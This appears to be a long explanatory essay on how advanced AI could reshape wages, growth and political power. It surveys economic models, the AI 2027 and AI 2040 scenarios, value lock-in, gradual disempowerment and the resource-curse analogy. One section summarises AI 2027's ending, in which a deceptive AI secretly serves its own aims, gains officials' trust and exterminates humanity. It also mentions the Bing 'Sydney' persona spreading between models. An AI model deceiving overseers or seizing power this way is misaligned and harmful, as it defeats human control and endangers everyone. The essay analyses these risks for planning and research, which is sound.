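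Automation can increase inequality well before machines do all the work. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) showed that automation raises the return on wealth, which enriches people who already own assets, and can leave wages stagnant. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, TheZvi asks why people should expect to keep owning the capital once AI systems can hold property and invest better than they can.

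### Tasks that stay slow and land that stays scarce

Many economists doubt that growth would ever be so fast. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, of the London School of Economics, expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution but thinks slow steps that AI cannot speed up much, such as drug trials, will hold growth back. He calls these steps weak links.

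Korinek and Suh's equations show how much a weak link matters. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, and there are unlimited machines to do them, output per worker still cannot exceed

A / (1 − Φ)²

at their starting values. If machines can do 61 per cent of tasks, the limit is about one and a half times the starting output. At 90 per cent it is 23 times, and at 99 per cent more than 2,300 times. So if one task in ten stays human for ever, growth must eventually stop, but only after it has delivered as much as 160 years of growth at 2 per cent. The limit is lower if the tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

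The same limit benefits workers. As the number of machines grows indefinitely, nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks, because only their work is scarce. Anyone who expects bottlenecks to prevent an explosion should therefore expect high wages, at least for those who can do the remaining work.

Land, minerals and energy are different, because people can't make more of them. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that earns a tenth of income to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about ten years, and within 25 years human labour was no longer scarce, even though some tasks always needed people. Growth eventually stops as well. Trammell and Patel think this point may be far off, since natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of world income. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues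 argue that explosive growth could cause an environmental catastrophe long before resources run out. Efficient machines would not prevent it, because people usually respond to savings in energy and materials by producing more.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith thinks that limits on AI could protect jobs. Suppose an hour of computing time can earn $1,000 designing drugs or save $50 on bookkeeping. A company will use it on drugs and pay a person to keep the books, although the computer is better at both. Economists call this comparative advantage. Smith stresses that it keeps wages high only if something limits AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or a cap on data centres. If companies can keep adding computers for less than a bookkeeper costs, the bookkeeper loses the job. The fixed resource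 in Korinek and Suh's model lowers wages because people and machines both need it. Smith also worries that AI might take the land and energy people need to live, and he wants laws to prevent it.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Some work might stay human because customers prefer it that way. The economist Alex Imas calls this the relational sector. His *What will be scarce?* begins with Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Imas expects many people to choose human work in a similar way as they get richer. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2 per cent are. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, Imas expects spending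 to move to teachers, nurses, therapists, hospitality and handmade goods. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, he said this was because people are naturally scarce.

He supports this with an experiment in which people bid for art prints. When there was only one copy of a print instead of many, bids rose by 44 per cent if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had.

Even a small preference of this kind would change the result of the full-automation model. Suppose the owners of machines save half their income and spend a fifth of the rest on services that only people can provide. Workers then get about a tenth of all income, however many machines there are. Their wages grow as fast as the economy, at 10 per cent a year in the first example, whereas in the basic model they do not grow at all.

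But the preference for human work has to last, and bids for prints today cannot show what people would pay after decades with machines that are kinder and more attentive than most humans. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They think people may find it hard to defend human judges once machines are demonstrably fairer. A government could also reserve jobs for humans by law. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, deliberately slowing automation makes wages grow steadily, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

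Imas claims only that labour's share of income will not fall to zero, not that it will stay at its current level. He thinks his argument applies best to rich countries. Countries that rely on making standard goods for export would lose that income before they had many rich customers of their own.

### Fifteen hours a week

John Maynard Keynes expected people to choose more free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would find it hard to stop working altogether. O'Neill and colleagues recall his warning that humanity would be "deprived of its traditional purpose".

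Keynes was right about income. Output per person is now about six times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain. He was much less accurate about hours. Around 1930, American and German workers each worked roughly 2,300 hours a year, or 44 a week. Counting holidays, Americans now average about 35 hours a week and Germans about 26, so Americans have gone about a third of the way to the fifteen-hour week he predicted and Germans about three-fifths.

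Keynes had noticed one reason why people might go on working. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from the wish to be better off than others, which he thought might have no limit, but he then set that wish aside. Imas's argument depends on that wish, since much of what he expects people to buy is valuable because others can't have it.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week applies less to full automation than it seems to, because he assumed that people would still earn enough in those hours to live well. In the full-automation model, people who own many machines gain almost nothing by working, but those who own none may not be able to live on a wage of A, however many hours they work.

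*Deep Utopia* (2024), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, describes a "solved world" in which technology is fully developed, society is well run and everyone has enough. Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people fill their days as healthy pensioners do, with sport, gardening and grandchildren. In deep redundancy, many of these activities lose their purpose too. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug gives the same fitness, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into the brain, and a robot might be better than a parent at much of the work of raising a child.

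Bostrom thinks life would still offer people a good deal if machines could do all work. They could enjoy themselves, have richer experiences than anyone has now, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that only count if they reach them by their own effort, as golfers do. Other people's attitudes could give them a purpose too. If a friend wants them to keep a promise in person, or their community wants its own members to continue a tradition, a machine cannot do it for them.

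Chess offers some support for this, since millions of people still play and study the game decades after Deep Blue's victory. But those players also have jobs, exams or families that need them, so chess is poor evidence of how people would feel if everything they did were optional.

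## Two written scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Economic models of full automation leave out politics and war, so they do not explain how a society would reach it or who would then be in charge. A scenario, a detailed story of one possible future, has to address both questions. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has written two of the best-known scenarios about AI. *AI 2027* (April 2025) was its best guess at what would happen, and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is its proposal for what should happen instead.

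### Dated stories and lists of types

Strategists at the RAND Corporation wrote scenarios in the 1950s to think through nuclear war, and governments and companies have used them ever since. They usually write several at once. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties about AI in different ways to get five contrasting scenarios.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark listed twelve ways the world might turn out, some without superintelligence, with no story connecting them. These five are among the most different from one another.

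| Tegmark's name | Who is in charge | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Nobody, though everyone respects property rights | Beside machines and part-machine humans, often rich from selling or leasing land |
| Benevolent dictator | One superintelligence | In comfort, in sectors with different laws that they can choose between |
| Enslaved god | The people who control a confined superintelligence | Well or badly, depending on the controllers |
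| Descendants | Machines that people regard as their children | Contentedly, while humanity gradually dies out |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans AI research | Much as before, but under constant watch |

In the libertarian utopia, people stay rich only as long as much stronger machines respect their property. Tegmark doubts they would keep doing so, and Hanson's retired investors would face the same danger. Under the benevolent dictator, nobody is poor or ill, but some people resent having no influence over humanity's future.

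Tegmark's list describes outcomes without dates, probabilities or the events that lead to them. A scenario that dates every step has to specify who builds the machines first, who gives them orders and how everyone else responds.

### How AI 2027 ends

A team of five led by Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was neglecting safety. The team began with the present, wrote what they thought would probably happen in the next few months, and continued from there until they reached an ending, human extinction. They then went back to a turning point in the autumn of 2027 and wrote a more hopeful ending. Separate supplements give the numbers, such as how much computing power the leading company would have and how much AI would speed up its research.

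AI 2027 follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. During 2026 its AI makes the company's research 50% faster, and junior programmers struggle to find work. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. By the autumn, hundreds of thousands of copies of a newer model are making about a year's progress in AI research every week. Then staff find signs that this model has been deceiving them, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of about ten company executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model, with the Chinese project only a few months behind.

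In the extinction ending, the committee lets development continue. The AI designs a successor that secretly serves the AI's own aims, and the successor's advice is so good that officials come to depend on it. For about two years life seems to go very well. The economy booms, robots fill special economic zones, people who lose their jobs get generous payments, and American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty. Both governments then adopt a jointly designed AI that is loyal to neither of them. In 2030, to make more room for its own projects, this AI releases engineered diseases that kill almost everyone within hours. It keeps scans of human brains and breeds tame, human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of whatever it does.

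In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off the deceptive model and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. To keep OpenBrain ahead of China, the president gives it its American rivals' computers. By the end of the decade, AI and robots do most of the work. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty almost everywhere, and people who invested in AI become far richer than everyone else. Chinese protesters, with help from AI, bring down their government, and a world federation forms under American influence.

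The committee still holds the real power because it controls the AI. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but according to a footnote, this arrangement could not last. The members would eventually have to either give up control of the AI or use it to end democracy. If they ended democracy, they could probably rule indefinitely.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that one AI in the story gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that technology that could cure most diseases by 2029 should also give people better vaccines, air filters and early warning of new germs. But in the story, governments by 2030 get their defences from the same AI that is planning to kill them. His objection is therefore strongest for a world with several independent AI systems, which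 he wants people to aim for.

### How the forecast has fared

*AI 2027* presents a best guess and does not claim to know the date. Its writers chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They recommended neither ending. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. Gary Marcus, who also criticised Kurzweil's followers, dismissed it as science fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

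*AI 2027*'s forecasts about 2026 have mostly held up. Coding agents spread quickly early in the year, as the scenario predicted, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up of responses to *AI 2040*, calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, a pace *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. That five-month lead is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

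The group's forecasts swung widely before this.

| Published | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully automated coding early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, as the likeliest course |
| Early 2026 | Fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
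| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Replacing the best AI researchers is harder, but the group's November update unanimously forecast it for 2027 as well. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of replacing the researchers in 2027 at somewhat under half and warns that some people may be overreacting to METR's report.

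The forecast dates swing partly because the group's earlier method extended the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete. People disagree about how much that trend is itself speeding up, and different answers move the date by years. The long-run growth models had a similar problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that the method had huge weaknesses, and the group now prefers to extend estimates of how much faster AI makes programmers.

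The November update changed only the dates. The events of 2026 do not test either ending, because everything *AI 2027* got right comes before machines overtake people. After that point, *AI 2027* has no trend to extend and relies on judgement about how committees, presidents and machines would behave.

### A future the authors recommend

The AI Futures Project announced the second scenario, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains the scenario's one artificial rule in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Americans make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as they normally would, and China cheats whenever cheating benefits it.

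The story starts with the same race between companies and countries. A US president, either already in office or elected in 2028, decides that the race is too dangerous and proposes that the United States and China inspect each other's AI computers and slow down together. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would prefer a draw.

| Year | American society in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
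|---|---|
| 2030 | The agreement takes effect, in the year when companies would otherwise have built superintelligence |
| 2032 | Countries limit the number of robots. The American limit is 80 million, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 |
| 2033 | Output is growing by more than 80 per cent a year, and each person gets a citizen's dividend of $25,000 |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts at almost everything, and both countries stop making it more capable. The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
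| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work |
| 2037 | Lie detectors become reliable, for people as well as AI |
| 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over a few decisions, and superintelligence follows |

The growth rates assume that machines can do nearly all work, as in the economic models. Countries agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year and to keep AI-run industry in special economic zones that all of them monitor. To show why they would need a limit, Alexander supposes that the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. The ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold within ten years, and America could easily crush its rival. The zones also keep the enormous new factories away from people's homes.

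The dividend replaces wages, and its size depends on how much computing power the country produces. The amounts are hard to interpret. Giving every American $1.6 million would take around seventeen times what the US economy produces now, but an economy growing 85 per cent a year becomes only about six times as large in three years. Alexander says the figures allow for extreme falls in prices, so they may measure something different from ordinary output. The starting amount is also unclear, because the review *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, a year before the one Alexander describes.

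In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) asked Kokotajlo what life would be like when almost nobody has a job, compared with about three in five American adults today. He expects people to feel incredibly wealthy, with cheap goods and new apartment buildings built by large numbers of robots. He is less sure about the social side, which he expects to be bewildering and sometimes frightening. He expects political parties to break up and re-form around new issues, and some ideologies to disappear, as some did during the industrial revolution. Society would still change more slowly than technology, because people would still think at their usual speed.

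In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists make good decisions more easily because they get advice from AI forecasters they have learned to trust. Many companies in several countries sell similar AI, so no single firm can use it to manipulate elections. Still, almost everyone would live on a payment that voters and politicians could reduce. The scenario's assumption that Americans choose well matters most here, because workers who lose their jobs also lose the power to strike.

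In 2040 governments split their authority. Elected leaders, or the Communist Party in China, continue to make ordinary policy, while AI systems take over what the scenario calls the sovereignty layer, which includes control of nuclear weapons. The AI systems would refuse to help a president who attempted a coup or ordered an attack for no reason. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers would come mainly from people. The intelligence explosion starts soon afterwards in the story, but he says this is only to keep the plot moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure it is safe.

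### Claims to galaxies

In the epilogue, each person receives a claim to part of the reachable universe and may sell it. People who own valuable assets on Earth can buy others' claims, so the rich of the 2030s end up with much of the cosmos. A tenth of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. A supplement suggests distributing another tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* follows up another of the supplement's ideas, that a rule built into every colonising probe could protect property far from any court.

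*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that dividing up the galaxies this way would make one decade's inequality permanent. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if energy is what keeps a mind running, the owner of a thousand could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. People who expected such a division would also grab what they could beforehand, when they most need to cooperate. The essay compares the claims to galaxies with the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after 1991. Most Russians sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers soon owned the companies. The essay proposes forbidding sales or leaving the more distant regions for later generations to divide.

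The Russian comparison is imperfect because many Russians sold during an economic collapse, while the people in *AI 2040* would have a large income and little need to sell. But for the same reason, a ban on selling would be only a small burden on them. Replying to readers of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that AI systems wise enough for the task should mostly settle such questions, and that the epilogue only illustrates what they might come up with. The essay's author thinks the world would be lucky to get the future in *Plan A*, including the epilogue.

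### Long stories and their odds

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Even at 95 per cent a step, the chance of all ten is about 60 per cent.

People tend to find a scenario more believable when it includes more detail, although added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the next year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's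 estimate was more than three times as high, even though the second scenario could not happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more believable.

Even if most details of *AI 2027* are wrong, a few people or machines could still end up with all the power by some other route. The future recommended in *AI 2040* has fewer ways to succeed, since the treaty, the inspections, the dividend and the handover all have to work well enough. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of *Plan A*, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, and he sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if that happens. Together, these figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 per cent chance of the good outcome. Those odds make the plan a poor forecast, but they are a reason not to try it only if another plan has better odds.

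### Objections to the plan and the authors' replies

Critics argue that the plan would not achieve its own goals, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that attempting it would destroy other things worth keeping. Several doubts are about politics. One reader of the announcement asked why the government would not take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them and the simplest proposal tends to win in a campaign. The reader thought a deal with China might even require a takeover, because no government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

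*Plan A by AI 2040* largely supports the plan but forecasts that the limits on robots would be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would suit one country, while a limit based on existing robots would suit the other. Within the United States, Democrats might demand strict limits to protect jobs, and Republicans might want generous ones to create wealth. It also forecasts growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year and suggests that the real world would probably be harder for people to understand than the world in the story.

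Another reader, commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, wanted to ban researchers from publishing any advances in AI, whereas the plan requires companies to publish almost everything. One author answered that a ban would restrict free speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that the team was open to stricter measures if there were enough political support. Supporters of faster AI, by contrast, reject the slowdown altogether. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the economy in the plan doubles every year, which supports his claim.

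### What planners can use

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They advise officials to use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, without relying on any single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. By this standard, a scenario is worth planning for if it is plausible, would matter a great deal and people are unprepared for it. The extinction ending meets this standard even for a reader who gives it a small chance.

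The same review explains why the dates deserve little trust. Almost no past forecasts in the field have come due, so there is little evidence of whose judgement to trust, and small changes in a question's wording shift the answers greatly. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Plan A*, most of that gap closes within a few years. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If officials slow AI down because they read *AI 2027*, its dates will turn out wrong.

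The reviewers want forecasts that show how each decision would change the outcome, and the two scenarios together come close. They begin with much the same race and differ mainly in whether the leading countries agree to slow down. But readers cannot tell from two stories how much of the difference comes from that agreement and how much from the rule that Americans always choose well.

### A future without a master plan

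Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained in July that *Plan A* "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true and that he misrepresents the proposal. The reply has a point, since countries would regulate their own companies and could extend the pause, and the plan tries to make the deal reversible. But limits on robots and growth would still decide in advance many things that people now work out as they go.

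Krier had already sketched a different future in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people in conflict, such as a noisy factory and its neighbours, could settle the matter themselves if bargaining took no time or trouble. In practice it takes too much of both, so governments make general rules. Krier suggests that everyone could have an AI agent that represents their wishes and bargains quickly and easily with other people's agents. Residents might accept money to put up with building work, or pay the builders to start later in the morning. Governments would still enforce basic laws.

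This sketch is short and has no dates, so it makes fewer claims that could be wrong than the long scenarios do, but it also gives a president little help in deciding what to do in 2028. The outcome also depends on what people own when the bargaining starts. Coase's argument was about avoiding waste, and a bargain can avoid waste while leaving most of the noise with the people who most need the money.

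## Forecasts about power: whether institutions would still serve people

Krier's bargaining agents would need courts and governments that treat ordinary people fairly. Several forecasters in 2025 doubted that such institutions would last. They focused less on growth rates than on why states and markets have served ordinary people so far, and whether those reasons would hold once machines did the work and the fighting.

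### A century in ten years

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered or invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this version of history, the Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with the atom bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

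The danger is that technical change would speed up while people thought and argued at the same rate as before and elections were held on the same schedule. If everything sped up equally, the same events would only happen sooner. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year presidency would see forty years of technical change, roughly as much as separates Ronald Reagan's first term from Joe Biden's. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

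Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow institutions can also hold technology back. In 2020 the Pfizer Covid vaccine was held up until a key American meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The gap between technology and institutions would therefore be widest where nobody needs permission, as with much software and many weapons. Countries might also drop safeguards, because a country that waived its permits for factories could soon have most of the world's industry.

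### How one group's values could last

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that such a decade could fix one group's values in place for a very long time, which they call value lock-in. Dictatorships usually end when generals change sides, officials stop obeying, the ruler dies or a foreign rival wins, but machines could staff the army, the police and the civil service. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so its loyalty never faded. Two countries could also bind their automated armies to a treaty that the machines would keep enforcing even after both countries regretted it.

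Accelerating growth would help whoever was ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). If a leader is one unit of time ahead of its rival on this curve, the leader's economy is

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

times as large. That is about 20 times at t = 1 and 148 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change.

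Preserving a set of rules exactly doesn't guarantee that people will always apply them the same way. American judges allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896 and rejected segregated schools in 1954 under the same constitutional promise of equal protection. A saved AI model would preserve the interpreter as well as the text, which makes lock-in more plausible. But a government whose officials never learned anything new would cope worse as the world changed, and a rival could take advantage. Lock-in for centuries therefore seems to require a single power with no serious rivals.

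MacAskill and Moorhouse think people may try to seize power with AI before any AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have power. The committee in *AI 2027* could seize power this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rival countries agree now to share power and wealth afterwards, while nobody knows who will win. A guaranteed fifth of an enormous economy is worth more to most governments than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once a country knows it will win, it has no reason to sign. Even if it had signed earlier, it might have no reason to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest only that AI might help make such promises binding.

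### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose power even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence large systems both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and simply because the systems cannot run without them. It argues that the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

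Companies pay people to make things and need people to buy them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output goes to labour and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output, so most production serves what households want. If machines took over the work, households would receive a smaller share of income, and companies could increasingly sell to one another. For example, if household spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, households would be richer, but their share of spending would fall from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable.

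The machines would still have human owners, so this could simply mean that a few people had most of the power. Kulveit's group expects the owners to lose influence too, because companies that insisted on checking every decision would fall behind those that let AI choose suppliers, staff and investments. There would soon be too many decisions, made too quickly, for people to check.

In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. News stories about it became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting would make models from other companies behave the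 same way.

Culture is the weakest of the three cases. The old limit on harmful cultures was very loose, since ideologies have caused millions of deaths without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that a culture made mostly by machines might not be bad in itself. They compare people's position in such a culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art may be flourishing more than ever while they have little influence over the countries they live in.

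States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed units in the city let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that June, after one general refused to lead his troops against protesters, other units went in and fired. The need for human soldiers is an unreliable protection against government violence, but an automated army would remove it.

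Each change would make the others harder to stop. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and then replace more workers. Using one system to repair another also has costs:

| Remedy | What it protects | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The state taxes AI and pays everyone an income | People's ability to buy things | Their hold over the state, which now supports them instead of living off their taxes |
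| The state controls AI-made media | Culture | Voters' independence, because officials influence what they see |
| Voters get more direct power over the state | The state's responsiveness | Its resistance to propaganda, which now needs only to sway voters |

None of this requires a plot by AI systems or anyone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume, because mass unemployment could lead voters to stop the process while they still could. Kulveit's group replies that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors. This argument is strong for armies, since a country with slower weapons may lose a war, but weaker for courts and schools, where a rich country could keep human judges and teachers without much risk to its security.

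### The analogy with oil states

Wiblin suggested to Morris that machines could free rulers from needing a contented population, much as oil does. Drago and Laine (2025) base a forecast on the same idea in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect AI to give governments and companies the incentives of a "rentier state", a country whose government lives mainly off a resource such as oil. They think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to build up other industries, and because AI, unlike oil, could be used to police crowds.

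Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether this is happening. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies began to supply shares similar to oil's, the analogy would be starting to hold. Imas and others expect demand for human teachers to survive. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want them, but a government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

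The analogy with oil is incomplete, because oil makes governments rich only when it sells for much more than it costs to pump. If many companies sold similar AI, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, leaving no huge profit to tax. The money would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, land or electricity. Governments would still not need workers, but they would have to collect revenue from many owners, who might demand a say in return.

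Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth promotes autocracy. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross reported that since 1980 oil states have been about 50 per cent more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that many of these countries were autocracies before anyone found oil. They tracked countries from as early as 1800 and found that reliance on resources did not lead to dictatorship in the long run. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and kept the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the state, a few companies or the public collects the income from AI.

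Some oil-rich governments have treated their people far better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, as Oman's sultan did after a long rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would work again, since AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

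Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. When Drago and Laine wrote, its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil in 1969. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after oil discoveries, but fairly strong democracies escaped this effect. Norway is still a limited test, because most of its government revenue comes from people and businesses outside the oil industry, and no democracy has yet been in a position where it needed almost none of its citizens' work.

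### Whether armies and factories brought the vote

All of these forecasts assume that ordinary people gained rights largely because rulers depended on them. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit's group cites, argued that European rulers who wanted money and men for war had to bargain with their subjects, who won rights in return. In Drago and Laine's older example, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield until iron, which was cheap enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, spread power more widely.

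There is good evidence for the link in the twentieth century. Roughly two in five British men could not vote before the First World War. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, partly because the old rules would have excluded many returning soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. Extending the vote alone did not have the same effect. In the United States the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918, as voters accepted the argument that a state that conscripted poor men to fight should also make the rich contribute their money.

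The historian Walter Scheidel went further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. In Japan, the richest 1 per cent received about 20 per cent of all income in 1938 and about 6 per cent in 1945. These two books are more about money than votes, but together they suggest that a state with robot soldiers would lose one of its strongest reasons to tax the rich.

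Other cases count against the premise that people gain rights because they are needed as soldiers or workers. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War and gave them no say in government. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have far fewer rights than citizens. Being needed seems to have helped people mainly when they could also organise and refuse to work or fight.

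Elites have also shared power out of self-interest. In 1867 a Conservative government in Britain roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that some of the British elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend more on public works, such as clean water, and less on favours. Two other economists, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, put more weight on fear of revolution. Party rivalry could continue under full automation if elections did, but automated policing might remove the fear of revolution. On this evidence, rights look more likely to last in countries that already have them than to spread to other countries.

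### Rights that outlast their causes

The end of conscription is a partial test of the forecast that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from anyone. The top American income tax rate did fall, from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Both countries still needed workers, so these cases don't show what would happen if a state needed neither conscripts nor workers.

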